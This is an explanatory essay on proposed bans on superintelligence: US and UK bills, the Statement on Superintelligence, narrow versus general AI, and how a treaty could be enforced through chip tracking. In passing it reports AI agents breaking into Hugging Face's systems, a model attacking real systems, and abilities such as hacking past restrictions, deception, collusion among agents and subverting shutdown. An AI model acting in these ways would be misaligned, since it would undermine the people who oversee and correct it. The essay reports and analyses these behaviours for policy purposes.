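In November 2026 OpenAI gave an example of general models moving into specialist work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes how GPT-6.2 used only reasoning and code to design the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that the research company Onava made and tested 322 candidates, of which 35, or about 11 per cent, attached to their targets. Eighteen of those 35 attached to one target, and only one attached to another.

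GPT-6.2 had help from specialist software, which turned its shapes into sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and helped to choose which candidates to make. The original study of RFdiffusion, a specialist model for designing proteins, reported a higher success rate, although the two studies may have filtered their candidates differently. Some scientists also suspect that language models partly reproduce proteins from their training data. However, OpenAI reports that for one new shape its model proposed two sequences that differed at 44 positions, and both showed signs of attaching.

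Computer tests also gave mixed results, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效*. An internal OpenAI model succeeded in building a protein around a required feature 43.7 per cent of the time, compared with 27.8 per cent for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 correctly predicted how a small molecule fits a protein about 93 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a specialist model. But the internal model scored 0.38 at predicting a whole protein's shape from its sequence, while the specialist ESMFold2 scored 0.93, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

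UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that Joy Jiao, who leads OpenAI's life-sciences research, still considers specialist systems necessary for key stages. According to Kasanmascheff's article *OpenAI*, the structural biologist Martin Pačesa expects specialist models to remain better at most individual tasks. But a laboratory does not need the best tool for every task. With GPT-6.2, researchers could switch from fitting a molecule to designing a protein by typing a different instruction, whereas each specialist model accepts only certain kinds of input. Many laboratories would probably accept slightly worse results for that convenience, just as most people use a phone instead of a separate camera.

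It is hard to draw a line around narrow AI, because a company could sell a general model as a protein designer by blocking other requests, and anyone who removed the block would have a general model again. AlphaFold is narrow in a stronger sense, because no instruction could make it write a letter. A regulator could distinguish the two by removing any restrictions and trying unrelated tasks, without having to decide whether either system really thinks.

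Driving seems like a narrow task, but Aguirre notes that a car needs a great deal of knowledge about the world to do it reliably. For example, a child may run after a ball that rolls into the road. A rule that kept the car's system narrow could therefore make it less safe. Narrow systems can also be combined into a general one, as Drexler intended, and Bengio and colleagues warn that several narrow agents might collude. A regulator would therefore have to examine groups of connected systems as well as single models.

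General models can also help to make narrow ones. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and Bengio and his colleagues suggest using it to make specialist models limited to one field of science. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that an OpenAI model could reproduce published AI tools for biology. Both approaches require a general model, so a ban on all general models would end this way of making better narrow ones, while an exemption for it would leave a few organisations with powerful general models.

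### Misuse of narrow tools

A narrow, passive system can still be dangerous. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that they had taken a drug-discovery model that normally avoided toxic molecules and changed it to favour them. In under six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The researchers did not synthesise any of the molecules. The model had no autonomy and little generality, so a ban on AGI would not have covered it.

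Aguirre accepts that some narrow systems need strict rules, and suggests that an AI system with expertise in virology should face closer scrutiny even if it is passive. In *Engineering the future*, part of *Keep The Future Human*, he adds that companies should not publish powerful systems for anyone to modify, because users can remove the safeguards. He also expects tool AI to bring more convincing scams, manipulation aimed at individuals, and large job losses.

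These harms would be serious, but a person has to cause most of them, and the police and courts can pursue that person. Someone with a list of poisons also still needs materials, equipment and skill to make one. A general model could help with all of these, and with using the narrow tool, so allowing only narrow AI would probably make misuse harder than it is now. Allowing general but passive systems would hinder misuse less, because someone planning an attack could ask them about every step.

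### How much benefit would remain

Nobody has measured how much good narrow AI could do on its own. In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre claims that people might lose "surprisingly little" by giving up AGI, but he supports this mainly with examples, such as systems that recognise speech or predict protein structures better than any person can. He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, formerly of DeepMind, who thought that GPT-4-generation models were enough for 20 or 30 years of extraordinary growth, but Webb was talking about general models. If the law allowed only narrow AI, people would lose the chatbots, coding assistants and translators that many use every day.

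Medicine offers some evidence for narrow AI, since AlphaFold's predictions are widely used and the lung drug rentosertib came from specialised tools. But rentosertib is still in trials, so nobody yet knows how many patients it will help. In mathematics the evidence favours general AI, because general models found the famous proofs of autumn 2026. But a proof is only text, so a general model that took no action in the world could in principle have produced the same ones.

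Software gives the best comparison between tools and agents. Based on figures from the GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues, developers limited to conversational agents would have done about a seventh less coding than they did with autonomous agents as well, and the loss in finished software would probably have been smaller. Agents have improved since then, and the loss would be much larger in a laboratory that could automate almost everything. An intelligence explosion could also start in such a laboratory, so a ban would deliberately give up the speed that automation would bring there.

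Allowing only tool AI could mean a large economic loss, because the argument for growth of 30 per cent a year requires machines to replace workers altogether, and tool AI keeps a person in the process. Output could still rise a great deal, but it would remain limited by how many people there are and how fast they work.

Aguirre accepts that cures would come more slowly and that this is a real drawback. But he argues that people can build AGI later, once they know how to do it safely, and that "almost everyone" would still benefit. How many would benefit depends on how long they wait. At today's death rate, about 7 per cent of the people now alive would die within ten years and at least 20 per cent within thirty. Tools that cured some diseases in the meantime would lower both figures, so the better narrow AI turns out to be, the longer people could wait with almost everyone still benefiting.

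## What the proposed bans would forbid

Aguirre could leave the limits of his rule imprecise because he was writing an essay. Legislators who want to impose prison sentences have to define the forbidden system precisely enough for a court to recognise it and for an engineer to know in advance not to build it. The three main proposals so far are the Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter of October 2025; the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill in the American Congress; and the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, in the British Parliament. They would forbid quite different things, though news reports describe them all as bans on superintelligence.

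### The Statement on Superintelligence

According to the Future of Life Institute's announcement, the signatories of the one-sentence call want a prohibition on developing superintelligence. It would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers would do the work safely and keep control of the result, and until the project also had "strong public buy-in". More than 70,000 people have signed, including Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety, a research and campaign group, contrasts the call with two letters from 2023. It meant its own letter to establish agreement that AI is dangerous, while the Future of Life Institute asked in its letter for a particular policy over a set period.

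The Statement proposes a moratorium that would end once its conditions were met. Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed it, titled his commentary *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. Both conditions have to hold, so a superintelligence that every scientist thought safe would stay illegal if the public did not want it. Nobody has the job of deciding when the conditions are met. A government that turned the Statement into law would need a body to report on what AI researchers agree about, as an international panel does for climate research, and a rule about whose opinion counts as public buy-in.

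Scientists may be unable to agree that a superintelligence is safe before anyone has built one. In that case the moratorium would become a permanent ban, which some signatories would probably accept.

The sentence does not define superintelligence, but a paragraph of context above it on the website of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* describes the companies' goal as a system that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A system that outperformed every mathematician and every lawyer, but wrote worse novels than the best novelists and ran companies worse than the best managers, would probably not meet that description. The Statement would therefore not ban AGI or any product now on sale.

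It is less clear when development begins. OpenAI says it is aiming for superintelligence, so its current work could already count. Development could also begin only with the training run that produces superintelligence. An open letter can leave that question to legislators.

### The American bill

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. Its best-known provision would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, whatever else it can do.

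A less noticed clause reaches much further by covering any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the sponsors define as a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six such traits. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is getting round restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call also lists the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify one's own functions.

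The clause covers possession and deployment inside a company, so a company could not keep such a model locked away for safety research, or avoid the ban by using the model internally and never selling it. The new Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, so the sponsors seem to expect that some companies could keep a model by removing those abilities. Removing hacking ability would be difficult, since a model that understands software well enough to repair it can usually attack it too.

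The bill would also impose an immediate pause on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The 20,000 chips that would need 58 days to reach 10^26 operations would reach this threshold in under six. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took about twice the threshold. A bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2025 to set up a testing programme put the threshold for advanced AI ten times higher, at 10^26. Aguirre would ask companies only to report a model trained with 10^25 operations, not to stop work on it.

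The pause would end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. That could take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the bureau's main mortgage rules did not take effect until January 2014. The president could end the pause early by filling the posts quickly and approving lenient rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty. Afterwards, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department, and would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before releasing a system publicly.

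Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve. The criminal penalties cover recklessness, so a prosecutor would not have to prove that a developer intended to build anything forbidden.

### From "match or exceed" to "exceeds"

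The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their description of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. Their one-page summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied the term to a system that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". The release of 23 September, reprinted by the *Orlando Advocate* as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, applied it to an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains".

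Suppose mental work divides into 100 domains, and compare three systems:

| System | "Match or exceed" across a "broad range" | "Exceeds" across "most domains" |
|---|---|---|
| Equals people in 90 domains, beats them in none | Banned | Allowed |
| Equals people in 60, beats them in 40 | Banned | Allowed |
| Beats people in 60, fails badly in 40 | Banned | Banned |

The later wording allows AGI, as long as it does not surpass people in most domains. On the day the sponsors published the earlier wording, OpenAI released Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported. A prosecutor could almost have used his statement as an admission under the earlier wording, but under the later wording OpenAI could accept the statement and still deny that Astra was superintelligent.

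The release also left out two smaller phrases from the summary. The first covered systems that "can easily be modified" to reach the forbidden level. Without it, a company could argue that a model was lawful because the company had switched off its strongest abilities, even if a customer could quickly switch them back on. The second covered systems able to disempower humanity by "undermining" the American government, while the release mentions only overthrowing it. A system that ran a very effective disinformation campaign might undermine the government without overthrowing it.

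Sanders's staff had already published another version on 3 September, in the press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. It lists systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands" among those that nobody may build. In the summary, the new agency would only help companies remove that ability.

The precursor clause would forbid most of what the later definition allows. A system that matches people at most cognitive tasks can probably do AI research, because AI research is a cognitive task, and the clause would then forbid the system. The clause would still allow a general system that is as good as a professional at law, accounting or teaching but poor at AI research, hacking, weapons design and deception. Nobody knows whether a developer could build such a system, or whether it would stay poor at those things as it improved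 at others.

### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in September 2026. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The draft published as ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines the banned system, a superintelligent AI, as one that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not mention human intelligence.

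The drafters therefore don't need to compare machines with people or argue over which people to use. A system could meet the definition by being extremely good at one thing, such as breaking into military networks, but a system that surpassed every scientist and could not harm the state would not meet it. An earlier proposal by Sobel, described in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, defined superintelligence as AI that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight "and upend international stability". The new definition is broader because a system had to be capable of all three to meet the earlier one.

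The draft also restricts three kinds of precursor:

- Resources, which means computing power to begin with. Large suppliers would have to keep records of who uses it.
- Skills, which are hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology. They count only when the system can exercise them independently, with people playing no more than a nominal part.
- "Accelerants", which means automated AI research to begin with.

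A person who developed superintelligence on purpose or with reckless disregard for the risk would commit an offence. The draft counts work designed to improve one of the four skills as work towards superintelligence. Someone who deliberately trained an AI agent to hack better on its own could therefore face life in prison, the maximum penalty, even if the model was small. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would have to order the model destroyed. The law would also bind the Crown, so Britain's intelligence agencies could not build such an agent to use against an enemy.

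Neither good intentions nor following a voluntary safety code would be a defence. A court judging recklessness could give credit for extra precautions meant to stop a superintelligence from emerging, but not for precautions meant to make one safe, such as alignment research. This is the biggest difference from the Statement, whose signatories would lift the prohibition once scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe.

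The draft forbids AI to carry out a substantial part of AI research with "material autonomy", which means that the system shapes the goals, designs or methods and no person has approved them before each important stage. A laboratory could use as much AI as it liked if its staff approved every stage. By contrast, the American bill would make a system that "greatly" accelerated AI research illegal even if people approved everything it did.

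Human approval would limit the speed of research somewhat. Chan and colleagues think a company might run 20 million AI researchers. If people spent five minutes a day checking each one's plans, the company would need about 200,000 full-time checkers. But one signature could cover the plans of thousands of agents, and a tired employee might approve plans without understanding them. A court would have to decide whether such signatures still counted as approval.

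The clause would also cover some narrow AI, because it applies to the design of chips for AI. Google has used a narrow system, AlphaChip, to lay out parts of its AI processors. Under the draft, British engineers who let a similar program decide a chip's design without approving each stage themselves could commit the same grade of offence as someone who built a superintelligence.

### Four systems under each definition

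The table applies the texts to four systems: a chess engine, a protein-structure model such as AlphaFold, a chatbot about as capable as GPT-4 that answers questions but cannot act, and GPT-6 Astra, a leading model that can work as an agent. For the British precursor rules, the table shows whether a developer could lawfully keep improving the system.

| Rule | Chess engine | Protein-structure model | Chatbot | GPT-6 Astra |
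|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement: far better than all humans at essentially everything | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| American summary, 3 September: matches or exceeds people across a broad range | Allowed | Allowed | Probably banned | Banned |
| American release, 23 September: exceeds people across most domains | Allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed | Arguable |
| American precursor clause: has one listed trait | Allowed | Arguable | Arguable | Banned |
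| American pause: 10^25 training operations | Allowed | Allowed | Paused | Paused |
| British definition: can seriously damage security by defeating the authorities | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Arguable |
| British precursor rules: improves a listed skill or automates AI research | Allowed | Allowed | Arguable | Mostly banned |

Every rule would allow the chess engine, although it plays better than any person alive. The rules would also clearly allow the protein-structure model, except that the American precursor clause may not. Knowing the shape of a toxin might help someone design a biological weapon, and a court could call that "uplift". Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about "medical breakthroughs", so he presumably did not intend the clause to cover such a model.

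Whether the precursor clause bans the chatbot depends on the meaning of "deceive". Any model that can write a story can write a convincing lie, so read literally, the clause bans almost every chatbot. A court might instead require a tendency to deceive, which would make the question one about alignment. In the British draft, the manipulation skill includes talking people into acts that foreseeably cause psychosis or lasting social isolation. This could apply to some companion chatbots, but only those that can talk people into almost anything, because the drafters exclude systems whose persuasiveness depends heavily on what they ask people to do.

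Astra is the hardest case. Under the release of 23 September, whether it is banned depends on whether "human" performance means that of an average adult, a professional or the best person in the field. Astra probably beats the average adult in most domains that need only a computer, but it certainly does not beat the best person in most of them. As for the British definition, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face's systems in July, but the company detected and stopped them, so the incident is weak evidence that such a model could defeat an army or a police force.

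### Whether the wording is too vague

American courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague for ordinary people to tell what they forbid. The phrase "could lead to" superintelligence is open to this objection, since nobody knows what leads to superintelligence. If the six listed traits are only examples, a prosecutor could add others, such as a good memory. Reason also points out that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and does not define it, though Casar uses it for the danger he most wants to stop.

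In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, calls the proposal "naive about the complexities in benchmarking". Models often score above people on a test but fail at a simple job the test was meant to represent. Whoever picks the test therefore largely decides the result, and Marcus warns that this would let authoritarians "play games with the rules". For instance, a government that disliked a company could pick the tests on which the company's model did best and declare the model superintelligent.

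Supporters can reply that legislators often write a broad rule and leave the detail to courts and regulators. The Sherman Act of 1890, which carries prison terms of up to ten years, forbids "every" contract in restraint of trade. Read literally, that would cover most contracts, and American judges have spent more than a century narrowing it. The British draft leaves much of the detail to regulations, and would require the Home Secretary to publish the reasoning behind the precautions required of developers and review it every six months. This would help honest companies. But antitrust judges could learn from thousands of cases, and few people would want that many about superintelligence.

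A compute threshold is hardly vague at all, but the number of operations is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. That is probably why Sanders and Casar also listed dangerous abilities.

### Whether the bans cover too much

Marcus supports an AI agency and might support a pause, even one lasting several years. He opposes a permanent, single-country ban on all research into superhuman AI, which he thinks would guarantee that the United States fell behind. His objection to the breadth would hold even if rivals stopped too, because the ban would forbid research that might show how to build the technology safely.

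Marcus also complains that the proposal concentrates on hypothetical dangers and ignores present ones, and he quotes the virologist Angela Rasmussen's wish to "ban banning things based on hypothetical risks". This criticism applies better to the bill's definition of superintelligence than to the rest of the bill, since hacking by AI agents is no longer hypothetical. Marcus wrote on 3 September, before the sponsors published the full bill with its list of precursor traits.

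Reason makes the opposite complaint about that list, that by the sponsors' own account the bill would outlaw AI that leading companies already have. In the release of 23 September, the sponsors said that existing models can get round restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI, and both abilities are on the list. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled may or may not show that AI "greatly" accelerates research, but Reason notes that the word "automate" does not need such a qualifier.

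The sponsors could accept this conclusion. Casar said the bill would "immediately halt" dangerous abilities, including AI's ability to develop new AI in place of people, so he seems to intend the ban to apply to present systems. Several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". But a campaign for a ban on *superintelligence* encourages voters to picture a future machine, and many would be surprised if the law also applied to a product they use at work.

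Daniel Castro, president of ITIF, a Washington think tank for technology policy, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" because more capable systems could speed up medicine and science and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). The ban on superintelligence alone would take away none of the benefits that people have now. The pause and the precursor clause would take away some, and how many would depend on how quickly the new department opened and how strictly it interpreted the list.

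Marcus suggests that the sponsors borrow a formula from Aguirre. Developers could continue to build narrow tools and systems well below the frontier in software, hacking and autonomy. They could build systems that combined more intelligence, generality and autonomy only after showing an independent authority, "with high assurance", that they could align, control and oversee them. Marcus prefers this to a permanent ban because it gives companies a standard to meet and so a reason to pay for safety research. The formula resembles the Statement's condition about safety, except that an official body would judge the evidence and the public would have no separate veto. Like the scientists, the authority would have to be confident about a system that nobody had yet built, and companies with billions at stake would press it to approve.

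The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, also declined to endorse the American bill. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, said that the sponsors deserved credit but that "a more measured approach" was needed, according to Roll Call.

### Danger that shows only after a system is built

Nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government. The second American definition and the British one both depend on that ability, so a court could be sure that a system met them only after the system had overthrown a government. Anthropic's tests before release did not predict that Claude Mythos 5 would attack real systems, even though that was much simpler to predict.

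Sobel has made a similar argument against relying on an emergency shutdown. In PoliticsHome, he defended his earlier amendment, which would have given ministers a "kill switch", but said it had limits. He asked what people would do about systems that, by their developers' own admission, were more capable than the best safety engineers and national security officials. If such a system could prevent its own shutdown, the only reliable time to act would be before it existed.

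Both bills rely mainly on forbidding precursors to superintelligence, which are abilities that legislators expect to appear earlier, when people can still detect them and switch the system off. Under the British draft, if a developer's work materially improved one of the four skills, a court would have to presume that there was a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. The prosecutor would still have to show that the developer ignored that risk, or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have stopped. The Home Secretary could also order a company to stop work for up to six months at a time if a skill was approaching a dangerous level, even if the company had broken no law.

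The earlier a ban applies, the more harmless systems it will cover, because many systems that show early signs of danger would never become dangerous. A narrow definition avoids this but may not apply until too late. Anyone who thinks that fully automating AI research would lead to superintelligence within a couple of years has a reason to accept the broad clauses, while someone who expects decades of gradual progress does not.

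The precursor clauses may also apply too late, because a company may discover that a model has learned to hack only after training it, when it already has the forbidden system. The American bill would make possession illegal, so a company that reported the discovery might be confessing to an offence. The British draft would have ministers set up a scheme to protect people who report accidental results, provided that they had taken the required precautions. Some rules would apply before training starts. The British draft would make developers filter their training data to reduce material likely to improve the four skills. The American bill would pause large training runs immediately and later require companies to submit their plans in advance. A company could obey these rules and still find that its model had learned to hack.

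### Where the bills stand

Neither government supports a ban. Donald Trump told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He was using "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so he may not have been rejecting a ban on what Sanders and Casar mean by the word, but he also said that he would not rein the technology in. In the same speech he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

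British ministers have been more polite. In a written answer for the government in November 2025, *Artificial Intelligence: National Security*, Baroness Lloyd of Effra accepted that the possibility of superintelligence must be taken seriously, despite "considerable debate and uncertainty". In a House of Lords debate two months later, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), she stressed what advanced AI could do for science, public services and growth. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that, on the day Sobel presented his bill, the government said it would not back it but was exploring narrower measures against threats to national security.

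Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, one introduced by an individual legislator, and Parliament gives such bills little time. Its second reading, the first debate on the principle of a bill, was set for Friday 13 November 2026. Bills low on the day's list often run out of time and go undebated, and very few private members' bills become law without the government's help. The bill would still matter if ministers adopted parts of it, and its clauses on hacking and weapons are the closest to what ministers say they are exploring.

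The American bill had little chance in a Congress that Republicans controlled. Unless both chambers pass it first, it will lapse when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the Congress elected in the November midterms. Casar has already described a smaller bill. On 6 November, the day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, he posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement. He then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" against it would be a priority in the new Congress and might win Republican support, according to Reason.

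A bill limited to recursive self-improvement would avoid most of the difficulty of comparing machines with people. It would also leave general chatbots and protein models alone, so long as they did not build other AI. But its drafters would have to define recursive self-improvement, the one thing Casar's present bill leaves undefined. They would also have to choose between the American approach, which forbids AI that greatly speeds up research, and the British one, which forbids research that people have stopped directing. The American wording would probably outlaw the models that, by Anthropic's figures, already do about a quarter of its research and development with only high-level supervision. The British wording would let Anthropic keep using them if its staff approved each important stage.

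## How a ban could be enforced

To enforce any of these bans, governments would need to find the people who broke them. Most proposals start with chips. People can copy and hide data and algorithms, but training a leading model also takes thousands of specialised chips, a building to hold them and a lot of electricity.

### Why enforcement starts with chips

Very few companies can make AI chips. One company in Taiwan manufactures almost all of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that only three firms make the fast memory the chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore count nearly every new chip, and governments could halt production if the counting failed. Koopmanschap and Barten think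 nobody could build a secret factory for leading chips today, because such factories are too large and complex.

Large data centres are also hard to hide. By January 2026 the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The H100 is an Nvidia chip commonly used as a unit of computing power. Satellites can detect a big site's cooling equipment and electricity supply, but this method becomes unreliable for sites below about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s.

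A smaller site could still break a ban. Suppose a company hides 1,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, about the rate of an H100 in training. Together they would reach 10^25 operations, the threshold for the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill, in about 116 days. The site would draw about 1 megawatt, a tenth of what satellites reliably detect, and the chips would cost around 31 million dollars at 2025 prices. With 100 chips, the same run would take more than three years. A regulator enforcing that threshold would therefore have to find sites of about 1,000 chips, which would require sales records, informants and searches.

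Sales records cover most AI chips but not all. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It could trace another 1.1 million only as far as China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to small companies and unknown owners. A thousand chips are 0.005 per cent of the total.

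### The draft treaty

The most detailed plan for enforcement is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council. A technical body under the council would count chips and send out inspectors. The main rules concern the computation used in training:

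| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 operations | Forbidden |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Allowed once American and Chinese inspectors at the site approve it, using only methods on an official list |
| Less than 10^22 | Allowed without approval |
| More than 10^23 operations of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Forbidden |

The limit of 10^24 is a tenth of the American bill's threshold. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. The drafters chose a low figure because nobody can predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do. Companies could keep running the models they already had, and the technical body could permit larger training runs for purposes such as self-driving cars and medicine.

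To make the limits enforceable, each state would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about 500,000 dollars in 2025, to a declared site or declare its current site. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, as cloud customers do. The threshold is 16 because that many chips would need two years to perform 10^24 operations, which would make it impractical to break the ban with a cluster under the threshold. States would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

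The treaty allows 120 days for all of this, but the timeline in the drafters' own appendix is longer. Governments would locate sites of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, more than 1,000 by the tenth day and more than 100 by the hundredth, but the smallest clusters would take two years.

Because better methods get more out of the same computation, the treaty would also restrict research on making general-purpose AI more capable, on training AI across scattered sites and on better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. Each state would penalise its own offenders. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in the riskiest organisations.

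A state suspected of having a hidden site would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council could order an inspection only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own territory. The draft relies on espionage to fill this gap. Both countries would keep spying on each other and would promise not to hide anything from the other's satellites, and members would offer asylum to informants and their families.

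Treaty members could not sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to states outside the treaty. If there were "credible evidence" that any state was building superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. A mistake would do the most harm at this stage, and intelligence agencies do make mistakes. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons that it turned out not to have. The council would review each attack, but the draft does not require its approval beforehand.

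### What already works and what does not exist yet

Governments already do many of the things the treaty requires, though for other technologies.

| Task | Existing practice | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Keep inspectors at private sites | American regulators station two at every commercial nuclear power plant | Enough trained staff |
| Watch sites continuously | The International Atomic Energy Agency uses more than 1,400 cameras | Adaptation to data centres |
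| Inspect suspected sites at short notice | The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states this right | Experience, since no state has used it |
| Control sales of chips and equipment | The United States restricts exports of both | Cooperation from every supplier |
| Confirm from a distance where a chip is | None at scale | Proven location checks |
| Monitor from a distance what a chip is doing | None that could resist a hostile government | Tamper-proof chips, two to five years away |
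| Prove that somebody has deleted a model | None | Any known method |

For the location checks, a trusted computer would send the chip a message and measure how long the reply takes. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. This approximate location is enough to show that a chip sold to Norway is not in Beijing. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes the method as novel but not invasive, unlike inspections, which are established but invasive.

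Monitoring what a chip does is harder, because a company may use the same chips to run an old model, which the treaty permits, or to train a new one. With the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a model does, so inspectors could make training impractical by connecting the chips with slow cables. They could also repeat a sample of the work a company had declared and check that the results matched. Chips that reported their own use would be less intrusive, but they would have to withstand tampering by a competent government. In 2024 a group of researchers estimated that such chips would take two to five years to develop. The treaty's drafters gave the same estimate a year later because they had seen so little progress.

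Without such chips, governments could still stop forbidden training by stationing people in the buildings and switching off any hardware they could not verify. The chips would let them do this without also stopping permitted uses of AI, which would make a ban much cheaper.

### A halt to building data centres

A blunter approach is to stop companies from housing more chips, without checking what the chips are doing. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a U.S. bill that Senator Sanders introduced on 25 March 2026, would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models "at scale", and any site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either very high-powered racks or liquid cooling. The Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas and carry out inspections.

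This would be easy to enforce in the United States, because nobody can build a 20-megawatt site without construction crews and a large electricity supply. But it would do little to prevent superintelligence, because existing data centres could continue training. The bill does not define "upgrading". If the word covered replacing old chips with newer ones, American computing capacity would stop growing and might slowly shrink, since AI chips last only a few years.

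The conditions for ending the halt also have little to do with training. Congress would have to pass laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, prevent job losses, share the industry's wealth, keep electricity bills down, protect the climate, let communities reject data centres and guarantee union jobs. A company could comply with the approval requirement and still train a dangerous model that it never released. And if Congress disagreed about union jobs, the halt could continue even after scientists had solved the safety problem. The bill is easier to understand as a way to force a general settlement with the AI industry than as a ban on superintelligence.

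It would also forbid exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws, which at present is probably every country. *Section by Section*, a summary of the bill, gives the purpose as promoting global coordination on AI safety. The export ban might persuade countries that depend on American technology to pass such laws, but it would give China another reason to build up its own chip industry. The bill faces the same 3 January deadline as the one on superintelligence.

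### What wears enforcement down

Anyone who thinks a ban might be needed later, but not now, has to consider whether it would still be possible then. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments are gradually losing the ability to restrain AI, and that some of the losses are permanent. Barnett, one of the treaty's four drafters, is concerned mainly with the spread of hardware, better algorithms and the release of dangerous models.

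Most chips are still in a few large data centres, but legal sales and smuggling are putting a growing number elsewhere. The treaty's drafters estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The number of untracked chips matters even if they are a small share of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips would be the first part of a ban to fail as dangerous models came to need less computation, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. Hidden chips would wear out within a few years, though, and their owners could not replace them if inspectors tracked every new chip.

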